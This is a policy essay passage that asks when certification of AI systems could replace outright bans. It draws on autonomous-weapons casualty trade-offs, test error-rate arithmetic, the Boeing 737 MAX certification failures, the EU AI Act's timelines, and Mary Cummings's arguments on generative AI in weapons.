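A ban is hardest to defend if Arkin is right that AI would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Suppose that in a year of war, soldiers on their own would kill 100 civilians by mistake, soldiers with an AI adviser would kill 70, and the AI on its own would kill 60.

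Asaro's answer is to have the AI advise a human, who would still make each decision. In this example, the ban on machine decisions would then cause ten deaths instead of 40. His answer is weaker when there is no time to take advice, as when missiles are approaching a ship. It is also weaker if soldiers approve whatever the AI recommends, because then nobody is exercising the judgment the ban was meant to protect.

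People who still support the ban have to accept those ten deaths, and they can't escape this by doubting the figures, since their objection was never about the figures. They can point out that other rules also prevent lives from being saved. Doctors may not experiment on patients without consent, for example, even when the results would probably save more people than the experiment harmed. But Heyns's reasoning would apply equally if the ban led to 10,000 deaths, and many people who accept ten deaths would not accept that. They would lift the ban above some number of deaths, even if that number is very high, and they should be willing to say roughly what it is.

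People who would let the AI decide have to accept that it will kill some people whose deaths no human considered individually, including the 60 civilians. They also have to count total deaths, not just deaths per attack. If a weapon halves civilian deaths per attack but its low risk to soldiers leads an army to attack three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. Their case also depends on the casualty figures, so they would have to withdraw the weapon if an update or a new enemy tactic made it worse than soldiers.

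They would also need to say whether the same reasoning applies in domestic policing, to a robot that shoots fewer innocent people than human officers do. It applies if the number of mistakes is all that matters.

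## What would a certificate need before it could replace a prohibition?

People who object to any machine deciding to kill won't accept a certificate, however good the evidence behind it. But if a use is prohibited because of the risk of error, lawmakers could lift the prohibition for systems that prove reliable. This would replace a fixed rule with case-by-case permission, a choice legal scholars have studied for decades.

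In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because drivers know what it requires before they set off, whereas "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterward what was reasonable.

A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to study the likely cases in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because someone has to work out what it requires each time. If a rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per case to apply, the rule becomes cheaper overall after about 91 cases. Frontier models that change every month will produce many cases, which is an argument for settling the details beforehand.

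Kaplow separated how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. By his distinction, Utah's 95% benchmark is a rule, though a more complicated one than California's ban, because a company can know in advance what it has to achieve. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 is closer to a standard, because officials decide what it means once they see the weapon.

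| Approach | Writing it | Applying it | Evading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Cheap, once lawmakers agree | An inspector has to show that the use took place | Rename the use, for example by selling therapy as "wellness" |
| Published threshold | Expensive, because someone has to choose a number and design a test | Testing is expensive, but reading the result is easy | Tune the system to the test, or repeat the test until it passes |
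| Case-by-case judgment | Cheap | Experts have to examine each system | Persuade or pressure the official |

Case-by-case judgment can allow harmless systems that a simple ban would forbid. But if officials decide what was acceptable only after something goes wrong, their decision comes too late to prevent a nuclear launch.

### When is permission better than a ban?

Suppose 1,000 systems apply for permission and 300 of them are good enough. A test that passes 95% of the good systems and 10% of the bad ones would certify 285 good systems and 70 bad ones, so about 20% of certified systems would be bad.

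Let B be the benefit of permitting a good system and L the loss from permitting a bad one, both compared with a ban. Permitting the systems that pass is better than a ban if 285 × B > 70 × L, so B has to exceed about a quarter of L. Without a test, B would have to be more than twice L, so even this mediocre test is very useful. In general, if a share q of candidates is good, and the test passes a share g of good systems and b of bad ones, permitting those that pass is better than a ban when q × g × B > (1 − q) × b × L.

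| Candidates that are good | Bad systems that pass | Certified systems that are bad | Benefit needed, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 49% | 95% |
| 60% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |

The quality of the candidates matters as much as the quality of the test. A regulator known for being lenient may attract worse candidates, which would move the regulator from the first row of the table toward the second. Retries also let more bad systems pass. If bad systems can take the test five times and the results are independent, each one's chance of passing at least once rises from 10% to 41%, and nearly half of all certified systems would be bad.

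Testing also costs money. If B is $10 million and L is $20 million, the test produces a net gain of $1.45 billion across the 1,000 candidates, so it is worth running only if it costs less than $1.45 million per candidate.

Monitoring reduces L. If a regulator withdraws a bad system after a tenth of the harm has occurred, the benefit needed falls from 25% of the original loss to 2.5%. A test that passed a tenth as many bad systems would have the same effect, but monitoring may be much cheaper. This is the best argument for pilots like Utah's, which start with few patients and close supervision.

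#### If the loss is catastrophic

Suppose a bad system could cause a loss 1,000 times as large as the benefit of a good one. With the same candidates, permission does more good than harm on average only if the test passes fewer than about one bad system in 2,500. To show that a test is that strict, its designers would have to try it on roughly 7,400 systems known to be bad and see every one fail. Nobody has that many such systems or would know how to make a representative set of them.

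Monitoring can't help if the first failure does all the damage. The rule also compares averages, which makes sense for acne apps because the gains from many good ones can outweigh the harm from a few bad ones, but a country destroyed by one bad system could not benefit from the others.

However, a ban can cause catastrophic harm too. If a navy loses a ship and its crew because a ban kept it from using an automatic gun, that loss belongs in B. Someone who considers the worst case only for permitting a use, and not for banning it, will end up banning nearly everything.

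### How Boeing's certificate failed

These calculations assume that the test's error rates are known. Those rates can be much higher if the people running the test want the product to pass. The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle sensors. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

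*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. In 2013, one of them agreed with a plan to avoid extra certification work and pilot training by presenting MCAS as part of an older function. In 2016, one raised concerns within Boeing, but not with the FAA, about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the problems that later caused the crashes.

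Boeing also knew that one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and had found the outcome "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the result with the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA still didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model, and the 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a plane first certified in 1967. The OIG still lists its recommendation to update the rule for such changes as open. Certifiers of frontier models would face the same difficulty constantly, because developers would want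 to present each new model as an update to one that had already passed.

The FAA was also slow to withdraw its approval. After the first crash, it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It grounded the MAX four and a half months after that crash, by which time a second plane had crashed and China, Canada and the European Union had already acted.

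Delegation is not a bad idea in itself. Boeing's engineers know the planes better than anyone else, the FAA could not hire enough people to replace them, and flying became extremely safe under this system. The FAA can also take delegated powers away. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review of the company, the FAA let Boeing resume declaring newly built 737 MAX and 787 planes airworthy. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 only in October, after years of delays, and *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the decision triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

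### Who could certify a frontier model?

No public agency certifies frontier models the way the FAA certifies aircraft. Britain's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR test them, but largely because developers give them access. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report is the kind of work a certifier would do, but Anthropic chose what METR could read and could have vetoed publication. A hospital or an army that needs to know whether a model is safe cannot rely on every developer to allow a critical review and its publication.

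Companies can already get some AI certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and reviews risks. Anthropic received a certificate under it in January 2025. A well-run company is more likely to make a reliable product, but the standard sets no limit on how often a model may misread a medical chart.

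The AI assurance profession is young. The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) identified problems with the quality of assessments, the skills of assessors and their access to information about the systems. Its first steps included a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, both of which the professions that certify bridges and aircraft have had for a long time.

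Another problem is that developers usually choose and pay their assessors. There is good experimental evidence that this matters and that governments can change it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment run with regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

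A judgment about a language model is harder to recheck than a pollution reading. But a regulator could still collect fees from developers, assign the testers itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests. None of this requires an advance in AI research.

### Europe's bans arrived before its tests

The European Union's AI Act combines bans and certification. It prohibits some practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. It requires a conformity assessment for uses it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. This is a documented check that the system meets requirements on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. For most of these high-risk uses, the company assesses its own product, without the kind of outside approval that Boeing needed from the FAA.

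The Act bars employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but allows many other uses of emotion recognition after an assessment. The preamble justifies the ban partly by the technology's unreliability and partly by the power that employers and schools have over the people they would be watching, which more reliable technology would not reduce.

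A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and postponed the high-risk duties. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the earliest of those duties would have applied (National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The ban began to apply on December 2 (European Commission, December 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*).

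| Part of the law | Became law | Applies from | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 months |
| Ban on nudification apps | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2024 | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 40 months |
| Duties for AI in products such as machinery | August 2024 | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 48 months |

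The high-risk duties need technical standards for how companies measure accuracy or document oversight, and the bodies writing those standards fell behind. The nudification ban needed no measurements, because making a nudification app more accurate would not reduce anyone's objection to it.

A ban passed quickly may still fail, since an app's owner can move abroad. Few politicians would defend nudification apps, but a ban can take far longer when powerful governments oppose it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than ten years without producing a ban. Utah, by contrast, set up a certification scheme for acne prescriptions quickly because it had to write tests for only one narrow task.

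The delay matters less if the use stays forbidden until the tests are ready. In Europe, companies can sell many high-risk systems before the postponed duties take effect, so the delay leaves the public with less protection. Under American medical device law, a company generally can't sell a new device until it has an accepted way to test it. A government that wants to replace a ban with a certificate should therefore keep the ban until it has a working test, the opposite of what the White House did with the 2024 framework.

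### Mary Cummings on generative AI in weapons

Mary Cummings is a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that governments should ban generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate (produce false output) and developers have access to physical test ranges.

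Her ban covers weapons with a human in the loop, even those that only assist an operator, because she expects people who receive a lot of false information under time pressure to become overloaded and then follow the machine without question.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) says AI-enabled weapons demand rigorous testing "rather than outright bans," and calls a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs smart home devices and plans routes for airliners.

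The two positions are mostly consistent. The 2025 paper proposes a conditional prohibition on one kind of AI. The later paper rejects a general ban on AI in weapons, most of which currently use older, rule-based software, but it still calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons. Both papers call for much better testing, and neither relies on an objection that would still apply to a perfect system.

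But her argument about practicality undermines her own ban. If AI is too widespread in civilian life to prohibit in weapons, generative AI must be too, since hundreds of millions of people have it on their phones. The argument isn't very strong in either case. Governments banned chemical weapons without banning chlorine, which has many peaceful uses, because the treaty forbids using chemicals as weapons. *AI and Arms Control* similarly judges that an absolute ban on military AI is probably infeasible but that governments could prohibit specific uses. Verifying such a ban would be hard, since software is easier to hide than a chemical plant.

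She also acknowledges that her condition is circular, because systems based on neural networks need exposure to the real world to become reliable but shouldn't be deployed there until they are. She thinks test ranges can solve this. But a range can reproduce only the conditions its designers think of, and she gives no figure for how well researchers would have to predict hallucinations. Like Amodei's condition for autonomous weapons, hers might never be met because nobody has said what would meet it.

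Cummings's evidence from self-driving cars supports her caution. In California crashes from 2023, she attributes 50% to possible false detections, such as braking for an obstacle that wasn't there, and 33% to poor responses when others did something unexpected. She writes that designers had anticipated neither problem and that both became apparent only after the cars were on real roads. If so, tests written in advance would have missed the causes of five crashes in six. However, these shares don't show how often the cars crash. The classification is also uncertain, because Cummings put false detections at about twice the number of missed ones in the 2025 paper but at five times in 2026.

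Some of her evidence about generative AI is out of date. She relies heavily on studies of GPT-4, including one in which it planned tasks successfully about 12% of the time, and she says such models cannot reliably do mathematics. But in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse*. Her stronger point is that nobody can predict when these models will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measured low consistency in newer models, which suggests this is still true.

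### Seven conditions for replacement

A certificate can replace a prohibition only if error was the reason for it, or if the remaining reasons are too weak to justify it alone. Where that is so, the failures of earlier certificates suggest seven conditions:

1. The use has limits that someone can check before the system acts.
2. The certifier sets a threshold before testing begins, and counts dangerous errors separately from minor ones.
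3. There are enough varied trials, in conditions close enough to real use, to rule out a failure rate above the threshold.
4. The tester depends on neither the developer nor the buyer, and sees every result, including the bad ones.
5. Someone records failures after release, including those that people catch in time.
6. The certificate expires when the model, its setup or its surroundings change beyond an agreed range.
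7. An authority can withdraw permission quickly.

The seventh condition depends on the fourth and fifth, because regulators can act only on what they know. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and said the company had at first held back footage of the dragging.

Not every certificate needs to meet all seven requirements in full. When mistakes are minor and reversible, good monitoring and a quick way to stop the system can make up for thin evidence because they limit the total loss. As the possible loss grows, the certificate depends more on evidence collected before release.

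| Condition | Acne prescribing | Choosing human targets in a town | Deciding on a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable limits | Yes | No, because the enemy changes the conditions | Partly |
| Threshold | Yes, though a crude one | None published | None possible for the decision itself |
| Enough evidence | Nearly | No | No |
| Independent tester | Partly | No | No |
| Monitoring | Yes | Difficult in combat | Too late |
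| Expiry on change | Weak | Unclear for retrained models | None agreed |
| Power to withdraw | Yes | Yes, but commanders may resist | Too late |

#### Acne prescribing

Utah's pilot comes close to meeting these requirements. If Nolla's app got through its first 600 patients with no serious error, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be 0.5%. That seems tolerable for a short list of creams and gels when the state can stop the pilot at any time. The bound for missed pregnancies would be much weaker, so the state should test the pregnancy hard stop separately with many made-up cases. The state should also require new tests whenever the company changes the underlying model, because the contract's amendment clause does not require them.

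With those two changes, Utah would have good reason to replace a temporary waiver with permanent permission. California could do the same if its lawmakers were worried only about patient safety.

#### Target selection in combat

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea could meet most of the conditions. It mainly lacks a stated threshold and an independent tester, who could see the results without publishing them. The Pentagon could supply both.

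Certification fails for AI that chooses human targets in a town, for reasons that better administration can't fix. Nobody can test the system on a representative sample of the next battle, and the system itself would have to judge whether its conditions of use applied. Monitoring is also weakest there. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that autonomy is most useful where communications fail or events move too fast for people, and that in these same situations AI is most fragile and no human can step in.

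Soldiers in that town haven't passed any such test either, as commanders may point out. If a careful trial showed that a system made far fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions, the risk of error would be a weak reason to keep a ban. But the trial would have to take place in a war, on people who had not agreed to it. Until someone finds an acceptable way to collect that evidence, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people is the better choice, even for people with no moral objection to the weapons.

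#### Nuclear launch

The decision rule gives no useful answer for automated retaliation. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, but supporters say automated retaliation deters attacks, so it could also save millions. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is, and small changes in the guesses would reverse the result.

Monitoring and withdrawal are useless after a launch, so the case for certification would have to rest entirely on evidence collected beforehand, and the only available evidence comes from simulations. Even perfect simulations could not supply a passing threshold for the decision to retaliate, because there is no agreed right answer. Governments should keep the ban on letting AI models make that decision, whatever their test scores, but could still certify software that only detects missiles.
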